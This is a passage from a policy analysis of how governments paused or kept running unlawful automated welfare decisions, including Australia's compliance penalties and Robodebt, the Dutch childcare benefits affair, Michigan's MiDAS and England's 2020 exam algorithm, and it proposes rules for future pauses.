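| Loss of one or two weeks' payment for repeated failures | 42AF(2)(c) | 6 March 2025 | Expected back in early 2027 |
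| Suspension for refusing work | 42AG(1)(a) | Probably 5 July 2025 | Restarted on 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for refusing work | 42AG(1)(b) | Probably 5 July 2025 | Expected back in early 2027 |

Ordinary suspensions continued throughout the pause. Jobseekers usually get five working days to give a reason or reconnect before a suspension takes effect, but in the Penalty Zone suspension is immediate. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the Penalty Zone, and rejected 27% of them (about 4,900) after speaking to the jobseeker. In those cases, the system had probably already suspended the person's payment. The most common reasons for rejecting a report were a medical condition and confusion about what the person had to do (21% each).

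Whether Daniel's payment is suspended or cancelled, he doesn't have the money on the day his rent is due. A suspension is easier to undo, since he may get the money later. But an official checking which parts of the TCF could do serious harm would have had to look at everything that can leave a person without money, including suspensions.

### Whether the pause held

DEWR told the Ombudsman that it was manually holding back the cancellations for repeated failures, and its quarterly statistics confirmed that they had stopped. This is decent evidence that the pause worked for that penalty. But if staff had let cancellations through at the old rate, more than 100 people could have lost their payments before the next quarter's figures showed it.

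In February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia was still sending jobseekers letters saying that their next failure could lead to cancellation. Someone who got one of these letters might have skipped a medical appointment to avoid a penalty that had been paused. DEWR's guidelines for providers did not mention the pauses until about June 2025, and parts of the guide that Services Australia officials use were also out of date.

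The consultancy Deloitte finished a technical review in June 2025. It found that the computer system had become increasingly unstable, which made wrong decisions more likely, and that the system's logic did not match the policy or the law. According to the Ombudsman's first report, Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. Adding the new discretion to the system would therefore not have been enough to make the TCF safe to restart.

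### Paying people back

By 1 December 2025, DEWR and Services Australia had paid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each. That is close to four weeks of the lowest payment rate, so most people probably got back little more than the payments they had missed. Anyone who had also borrowed at high interest or paid a late rent fee had to claim those costs separately.

The Ombudsman found this process neither fair nor reasonable, because it made jobseekers prove the consequences of an official mistake years after the event. DEWR's first letter did not state when the cancellation had happened. DEWR invited people it had refused compensation to send more information, and 54 of roughly 300 did. Some of the others may have had no good claim, but the missing date also made a refusal hard to contest.

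DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it. It now searches its records for people likely to be eligible for compensation under any of the cancellation rules and invites them to claim for financial and other losses. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) (Centrelink is the public name for the benefit service) reports that the government has invited more than 50,000 people. Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, estimates that 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally.

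The three totals measure different things. The 964 are people whom DEWR unlawfully penalised under one paragraph of the Act. The 50,000 are people who may have a claim, and the 310,000 is an estimate by the system's critics, based on their own reading of the law. Even if only a tenth of the 50,000 have a good claim, the mistakes outside that paragraph will have harmed about five times as many people as the mistake that led to the first pause.

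### The restart

In August 2026, the present secretary, Simon Duggan, set the test for restarting penalties. According to his *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, each penalty may resume only once he is satisfied that the decision-making and computer systems "will operate as intended and in line with the law". Restarting the first two penalties depended on DEWR completing its system tests and other checks. DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* confirms that both restarted on 26 October.

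The first half of this test would not have prevented the original mistake, because the software had operated as intended since 2018. Preventing another one therefore depends on the second half, compliance with the law, which the secretary judges himself. The Ombudsman's recommendation had also left that judgment to him.

Neither half covers the quality of the information providers supply. From July to September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 jobseekers who were close to entering the Penalty Zone and found that 51% could not meet the requirements their providers had set. Most of these people had disclosed new information. A system that fully complies with the law could still penalise people for missing tasks they could not do.

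The welfare groups that signed the joint statement belong to DEWR's reference group on the TCF. They object that DEWR has not adequately shown how it fixed the unlawful decision-making, that questions about the legality of suspensions remain unanswered, and that people routinely wait more than three hours on its phone line for help with unfair penalties. The groups want to abolish the TCF, so no test would fully satisfy them. Their complaint about the phone line is still serious for this restart, because a person who needs help to reconnect has four weeks before the payment ends.

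The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, also claims that the restarted rules allow cancellation without human oversight. DEWR's plans partly support this. Duggan lists human involvement "where required by law" among the safeguards for the penalties that are still paused, but describes the changes to the restarted ones as IT work, better guidance and unspecified "additional safeguards". The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) says the government has set aside $44 million, largely for human decision-makers. DEWR may have restarted the more automated penalties first because they needed fewer new staff, but at 80,000 cancellations a year, or about 1,500 a week, a 1% error rate would affect about 15 people every week.

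The penalties have also returned before DEWR has finished a safeguard that Parliament ordered in 2022. The Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, which would set binding rules for using technology in employment services. The framework has to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. DEWR drafted one in 2022 and 2023, then delayed it to match the government's wider rules on automated decisions, which still do not exist. The Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have adopted the draft and revised it later. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was considering the responses when the cancellations restarted.

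A Digital Protections Framework might not have prevented the unlawful cancellations. Parliament created the duty in the same Act as the discretion, so DEWR would have needed to finish the framework immediately. But DEWR's earlier draft would have required reasonable steps to check the quality of automated processes, and under that rule someone might have asked sooner what the existing checks tested. After more than four and a half years, the Act's main defect looks like its lack of a deadline for the framework.

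### A specification for the next pause

A single case cannot show how long departments usually take to pause a faulty system, especially as inquiries seldom cover systems that were stopped quickly. The TCF was also fairly easy to pause, because people keep their money when a penalty stops, whereas pausing a system that grants benefits would leave people waiting for payments. Nobody can know whether DEWR would have obeyed stricter rules, given that it left the Digital Protections Framework unfinished for years.

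Despite those limitations, the record shows where time was lost and where people lacked protection. A department could write rules for each of those points before it next needs them. The time limits below are judgments rather than findings.

| Part of a pause | What DEWR did | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Took almost six weeks to seek formal advice | Whoever receives the warning tells the accountable official and every agency that runs the system within two working days |
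| Decision | Paused more than three months after the draft advice | The official obtains draft advice within 30 days and pauses if it finds the decisions probably unlawful |
| Scope | Stopped one legal provision after another for a year | The pause covers every automated step that may share the fault and can leave the same people without money |
| Confirmation | Held cancellations back manually and published quarterly counts | Engineers switch off the function, and the official gets a daily count of any decisions that still go through |
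| Notice | Told the Ombudsman after almost five months and the people affected after eleven | The agency tells the Ombudsman, frontline staff and the public within a week, and withdraws outdated letters |
| Remedy | Reviewed each case and asked people for evidence | The agency repays the lost benefit automatically, then helps people claim for other losses |
| Restart | Left the decision to the secretary | An outside reviewer publishes the test results before the penalty returns |

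If DEWR had followed the first two rules, it would have paused the cancellations around the end of October 2023. Assuming, as before, that cancellations happened at an even rate, pausing then would have spared about 290 of the 360 people who lost their payments during the delay.

Departments will worry most about pausing on draft advice, since drafts can be wrong. An interim pause should expire after a set period, such as 60 days, unless the official renews it in writing. This forces someone to finish the advice, which took DEWR until September 2024. The agency can also list the people whose penalties it paused and decide their cases later if the advice changes, whereas it cannot undo the harm to someone who went a month without money for food.

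The proposed scope is wide, and applying it to every suspension would remove most of the pressure on jobseekers to attend appointments. A department could reasonably decide that this goes too far, but it would then need a milder protection for the steps it leaves running, such as the Ombudsman's proposal to give people in the Penalty Zone five days to respond before a suspension. Including section 42AM in the July pause would have cost much less. Payments at that stage are already suspended, so halting cancellations costs the government almost nothing until recipients reconnect, and it spares them from reapplying.

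Automatic repayment would have given money to some people whom an official could lawfully have penalised. On DEWR's figures, they were about a third of the 964, and paying them four weeks' benefit at the lowest 2025 rate would have cost under $500,000. DEWR would have saved part of that by not reviewing the cases one by one, and everyone else would have been paid sooner.

The outside reviewer does not need the power to forbid a restart. Publishing the test results a few weeks beforehand would give the secretary time to respond and let welfare groups argue about evidence instead of assurances. DEWR expects to bring back the repeated-failure penalties in early 2027, and its old cancellations would be good material for testing them. The reviewer could take 100 of these cases, remove the outcomes, and give the files to officials using the repaired system. DEWR's own review suggests that the officials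 should let about two thirds of these people keep their payments. If they cancel nearly all of the payments, they will still be acting as though the law required cancellation, despite the changes to the software.

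## Inquiries into systems that were stopped and systems that were not

DEWR took almost ten months to act on a warning that its cancellations were unlawful. Officials running Robodebt, the earlier Australian debt-recovery scheme, took about five years. Other public bodies have dropped faulty systems within weeks. Inquiries, court records and audits make it possible to compare who had a credible warning in each case, who could have stopped the system, and what finally stopped it.

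### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office gave the benefits agency, then called the Department of Human Services (DHS), only annual totals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how a DHS program divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, DHS asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they did not.

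Priya, an invented recipient, earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Her annual income is $26,000, so the program attributes $1,000 to every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, she appears to have received too much:

$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = \$5{,}850.$$

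She owes nothing. The method would have been accurate if she had earned the same amount all year, but people often claim benefits because their income has stopped or changes from week to week.

DHS had rarely used averaging before Robodebt, and when it did, officials usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been steady. Robodebt made averaging the default for anyone who did not respond, and in a 2015 pilot about 60% of recipients did not respond at all. The debts went back as far as 2010–11, so Priya might have needed payslips from an employer that had since closed.

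The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a test that DHS ran in 2014. Just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, but DHS knew before the launch that averaging rarely gave the right answer.

### What the warnings met

The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits law, objected early. In late 2014 one of its lawyers advised that a debt based on averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 a DSS official strongly advised against the proposal. In February the minister signed a brief that said the law would have to change.

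DHS officials then removed the references to averaging from the proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March said there would be "no change to how income is assessed". The committee approved it without learning about the averaging or the legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a DHS manager had intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the submission.

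Frontline staff could see the problem in individual files. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt properly. She then raised her concerns with her director and, in January 2017, wrote to the head of DHS. The same day, the head of DHS emailed all staff to say that the department had not changed how it assessed income. The Royal Commission found that this was false and that the department head had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

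Outside bodies did little better. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in January 2017, DSS first withheld its 2014 advice. It later supplied that advice with a new, incorrect one, and falsely explained that DHS had changed the scheme in response to DSS's concerns. The Ombudsman relied heavily on an assurance from the head of DSS that the scheme was lawful, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It made no finding of corrupt conduct against the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

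In March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. He told DHS to recalculate one person's debt from fortnightly pay records. DHS lawyers saw no grounds for appeal, so the department complied in that case. It felt free to keep averaging in others because some tribunal members still accepted the method. The Canberra Times points out that first-level decisions were unpublished and that an appeal would have made them public, so complying one case at a time let DHS keep the scheme and avoid publicity.

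Tribunal members correctly identified the cause that the cases shared, but individual review did not require anyone with power over the system to respond. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that both departments bring significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal publish them. It also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

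### A pause with the wrong test

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that DHS paused Robodebt's online system in January 2017 and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report in April. The Attorney-General's Department describes a narrower suspension from February to August, when DHS stopped applying averages to people who had received a first letter but had not finished the review. These may be two different measures, and neither ended the scheme.

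While the restrictions were in place, DHS made the system easier to use and required a manual step before staff applied an average. Those changes could help someone who had trouble with the website, but not Priya, because a person dividing her income by 26 gets the same answer as a computer. The minister was unwilling to reconsider averaging itself, partly because he believed Cabinet's decision bound him.

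A test for resuming the system would have exposed the fault if it had covered whether an annual total could legally prove fortnightly income. Instead, DHS and its critics argued about error rates. DHS had said that about 80% of the letters it sent in late 2016 led to a debt, and critics called the rest a 20% error rate. Neither figure measured whether the debts were valid, and many of the debts in the 80% could have been false too.

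### What ended Robodebt

In August 2018 a law firm sent DSS draft advice on the legality of averaging. DSS paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised or sent to the minister. The new head of DHS, who had not designed the scheme, had already asked her chief lawyer whether the department had made an error, and the lawyer had reassured her.

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the Department of Human Services (DHS) recalculated it five days later. In March, government lawyers advised in a draft that she had a good chance of winning and suggested seeking an opinion from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General. DHS took five months to deliver the brief. The opinion arrived on 24 September, the responsible minister learned of it on 29 October, and the Department of Social Services received it on 7 November. On 19 November the government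 announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. Parliament had not changed the law since 2015, so ministers could have given the same order at any time since then.

Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people (Carney 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The government had to repay or cancel $1.751 billion, including $751 million that people had already paid (Doraisamy 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement approved*). The 2021 class action settlement added $112 million. In June 2026, more than six years after the averaging stopped, the Federal Court approved another settlement, worth $548.5 million, because the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence. About 125,000 claimants have registered (SBS 2026). If they share $475 million in compensation, they will receive an average of $3,800 each.

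### Savings already in the budget

The government had budgeted for Robodebt to save $4.772 billion. The scheme saved an estimated $406 million and cost $971 million to run, suspend and wind up, a net loss of $565 million, not counting most of the compensation.

An official who believed the budget figure would have overestimated the savings lost by pausing by a factor of almost 12. In the earlier pause calculation, the probability of a fault at which an official should pause rises in proportion to the cost of stopping. If lost savings were the whole cost, an official who should have paused at a 5% chance of a fault would have waited until the chance reached about 59%. Even the $406 million overstates what a pause would have lost, because money taken unlawfully is not a saving.

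The Royal Commission found that the focus on promised savings meant stopping was "never an option". It also found that DHS officials wanted to avoid giving superiors bad news. For example, a manager decided not to send the head of DHS a draft brief that included the results of the 2015 pilot.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to document their costs afterwards. If a form lacked a signature or a parent had not paid a small part of the fee, the tax authority could demand a whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk and sent those with high scores to staff for checking. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including in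 this model.

In March 2017 an internal legal adviser wrote that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report criticizing the authority's treatment of the same group of more than 200 families and also recommended compensation.

The tax authority believed that the law required it to demand full repayment, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had long agreed. In October 2019 the court changed its interpretation and held that officials could demand a proportionate amount. Parliament's inquiry report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. By then it had promised €30,000 to each recognised victim, without requiring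 proof of the exact loss. This was quicker than assessing every claim, but parents with larger losses still had to wait for a second process.

Switching off the risk model in 2017 would have reduced discrimination in the choice of families to check, but not the repayment demanded from a family that staff had already selected, since that came from the repayment rule. An official deciding what to pause would have had to look at both the model and the rule.

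### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The program looked for conflicts between claimants' records and employers' reports, then sent claimants an online questionnaire. If they did not answer within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case. Many of them had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their accounts. The agency could demand the benefit back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and seize wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

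One of MiDAS's methods closely resembled Robodebt's. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described claims that MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks, making people appear to have worked while receiving benefits.

Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. The state reviewed 22,427 of these findings and reversed 20,965, or 93%. The agency refunded about $21 million. Some people had gone bankrupt by the time the state agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

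Michigan acted within about five months of the lawsuit, faster than the Australian government did with Robodebt, but the agency had already been running the system for 18 months when it was sued. It could have checked a few hundred findings in the first week.

### Three early halts

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust teachers' proposed grades. The model relied mainly on each school's past results and the teachers' ranking of pupils, so an excellent pupil at a school with poor past results could lose a grade. Pupils in small classes mostly kept the grades their teachers proposed, which favoured private schools. In July, a parliamentary committee raised concerns about the model's fairness. When A-level results came out on 13 August, the model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades.

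Scotland had already withdrawn a similar set of results after protests. Ofqual and the education secretary withdrew theirs on 17 August, four days after publication, and let pupils keep whichever grade was higher without having to appeal. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, which made grades harder for universities to compare. Ministers quickly accepted that drawback once they faced hundreds of thousands of pupils and parents with the same complaint on the same day.

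Amsterdam spent several years building Smart Check, a machine-learning model that selected welfare applications for investigation. An early version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. In 2023, the city tested the new version on about 1,600 real applications. According to a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw (2025), this version was biased against Dutch nationals and women, and the city could not show that it selected applications better than caseworkers did. The city ended the project that November.

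Amsterdam went ahead with its pilot even though a council representing benefit recipients had already objected to the whole idea. The city stopped when its own measurements showed poor results. It is the best example here of an agency finding a fault because it had planned to check for faults.

In April 2025, the US Social Security Administration introduced a new fraud check on benefit claims made by telephone and held each claim for three days while the check ran. An internal document obtained by the news site Nextgov/FCW showed that the check had found two claims with a high probability of fraud out of more than 110,000, and had slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. The agency dropped the blanket hold within about two months.

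The agency had an unusually strong reason to stop, because the check created a backlog in its own offices. Robodebt did far more harm to the people it targeted, but they had to do much of the work of disproving a debt themselves.

### South Africa's order that has not taken effect

South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for people with almost no income. It now pays R370 (about $23) a month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that regulations from April 2022 made applications online-only and in many cases treated the result of automated checks as final. The software searched government databases and looked for deposits in the applicant's bank account. It could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for someone else. Appeals were also online-only.

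The same article reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and that the government cut the budget by billions of rands. The fall does not measure the program's errors, because applicants also had to meet the new income rules. But the finance ministry would lose some of the saving if the checks became more generous.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several regulations invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income threshold and progressively increase the grant. In March the judge gave permission to appeal because of the case's "complexity and seriousness", allAfrica reported. Under South African law, an appeal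 normally suspends the order until the higher court decides.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the government warned that obeying the High Court could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges asked whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough for people without phones or internet access. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled on 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant.

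The R139 billion combines several changes. The government once estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group. Paying all of them at the current rate would cost about R46 billion a year more than paying 8 million:

$$(18.3 - 8) \text{ million} \times 370 \times 12 \approx \text{R}46 \text{ billion}.$$

Most of the remaining cost presumably comes from a larger grant and a higher income threshold. A court could suspend the bank check while it considers those more expensive changes. The applicants challenged everything together, which made sense for people who need a larger grant as well as a fair decision, but it also allowed the government to cite a much larger cost in court.

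### The cases compared

The times in the table start from the earliest well-documented warning that someone in authority could have acted on. There were probably earlier complaints in every case.

| System | Credible warning | Who could stop it | What stopped it | Time taken | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Internal legal advice, late 2014 | Ministers and the heads of two departments | The Solicitor-General's opinion, during a court case | About 5 years | Debts refunded or cancelled, with more compensation approved in 2026 |
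| Dutch childcare benefit recovery | Internal legal memo, March 2017 | Ministers and the tax authority, which believed the law required full repayment | A change in the highest court's interpretation | About 2½ years | €30,000 for each recognised victim, with larger claims assessed later |
| MiDAS fraud findings | Lawsuit, April 2015 | The state unemployment agency | The agency, while facing the lawsuit | About 5 months, after 18 months in use | Most reviewed findings reversed, with a further settlement in 2022 |
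| England's exam grades | Parliamentary committee, July 2020 | Ofqual and the education secretary | Public protest | About 5 weeks, and 4 days after results | Grades replaced for everyone |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Pilot results, 2023 | The city government | The pilot results | Months at most | No public redress scheme |
| US telephone-claims check | The agency's own figures, spring 2025 | The agency's leaders | Delays and almost no fraud found | Weeks | Held claims went ahead |
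| South Africa's grant vetting | Court challenge, July 2023 | The minister, by changing the regulations | Nothing yet, because the appeal suspends the order | More than 3 years so far | None yet |

### Why some took so long

Ministers ended Robodebt without new legislation, so a lack of legal power explains little of the delay in stopping it. It explains more of the Dutch affair, because officials were following the highest court's reading of the law. The government could still have asked parliament to amend that law once it knew how full repayment was harming families. The lack of power was more serious outside the departments. In Australia, the Ombudsman could only make recommendations, and tribunal members could decide only the case in front of them.

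Some people inside the Australian and Dutch governments knew about the problems years before they became scandals, but the knowledge stayed with lawyers, caseworkers and middle managers, or reached their superiors in a softened form. In Amsterdam, the results went to the people deciding whether to continue. The Australian government stopped Robodebt's income averaging eight weeks after the Solicitor-General's opinion, which gives some support to the view that better information would have been enough. But officials had spent years avoiding a question whose answer they had reason to fear, so their ignorance was partly a result of other pressures.

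Money and politics fit the differences in delay better. Australia had already budgeted for Robodebt's savings, Dutch ministers had promised to be tough on benefit fraud, and South Africa had reduced the grant's budget. Michigan collected large penalties from the people it accused. By contrast, the telephone check was taking up the US agency's time, and Amsterdam did not yet depend on its model. England's exam model saved no money, but ministers had a political reason to keep it because they had promised to prevent grade inflation. They gave up that promise in four days, so a political commitment does not always cause a long delay.

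Dependence on a vendor has the weakest support as an explanation. Contractors helped build MiDAS, but Michigan could still stop its automated findings. Robodebt began inside DHS, and the Dutch tax authority ran its own recovery process. DHS hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help fix the scheme, but the Royal Commission found that the head of DHS decided the department should not receive PwC's nearly finished, critical report. Vendor dependence could still matter a great deal where an agency cannot change the software without the supplier or lacks the staff to replace it.

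Outside pressure worked quickly on the exam grades but slowly on Robodebt, although criticism of Robodebt was intense by January 2017. One likely reason is that pupils had parents, teachers and newspapers on their side, while ministers had spent years associating benefit recipients with fraud. The government also used the media to single out recipients who criticised the scheme. Another is that pupils learned of the fault at the same time and could see that others had the same problem. Robodebt letters arrived separately over several years, and many people assumed that they had made a mistake themselves.

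These explanations overlap too much for seven cases to separate them. The systems with the strongest financial incentives also affected poor people, who tend to have less political influence. It would help to compare them with a scheme that targeted wealthy taxpayers and had large budgeted savings, or one that affected benefit recipients but saved nothing. The telephone check comes closest to the second, and the agency dropped it quickly, which slightly favours the financial explanation. But the check was also a small administrative step that nobody had to defend in Cabinet.

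The reforms since Robodebt mostly address the flow of information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has changed the budget process and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Carney concludes that Australia has restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but neglected systemic harm and its deeper causes. He is not a neutral observer, since DHS ignored his rulings, but the comparison supports him on this point. In 2024, for instance, DEWR's secretary had the power to act and a draft legal opinion but still waited more than three months.

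### The cases nobody investigated

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so the systems they investigate are a badly skewed sample of those that develop faults. Suppose 100 public systems develop a serious fault, and officials stop 80 within weeks but leave 20 running for years. If investigators write detailed reports on 15 of the slow cases and two of the quick ones, 88% of the reports will describe long delays, although only 20% of the systems had them.

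The same problem affects the search for causes. Suppose that budgets had counted on savings from 16 of the 20 slow systems and 60 of the other 80. The shares would be 80% and 75%, so the incentive would explain almost nothing, but it would look like a strong explanation to someone who checked only the slow systems. The financial explanation therefore deserves only moderate confidence, even though it has good documentary support within Robodebt.

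The early halts are unusual too. The public knows about the exam model because every pupil got a result on the same morning, about Smart Check because Amsterdam let journalists study it, and about the telephone check because someone leaked a document. An agency that notices a bad rule and removes it the next day may leave no record except an entry in a software log.
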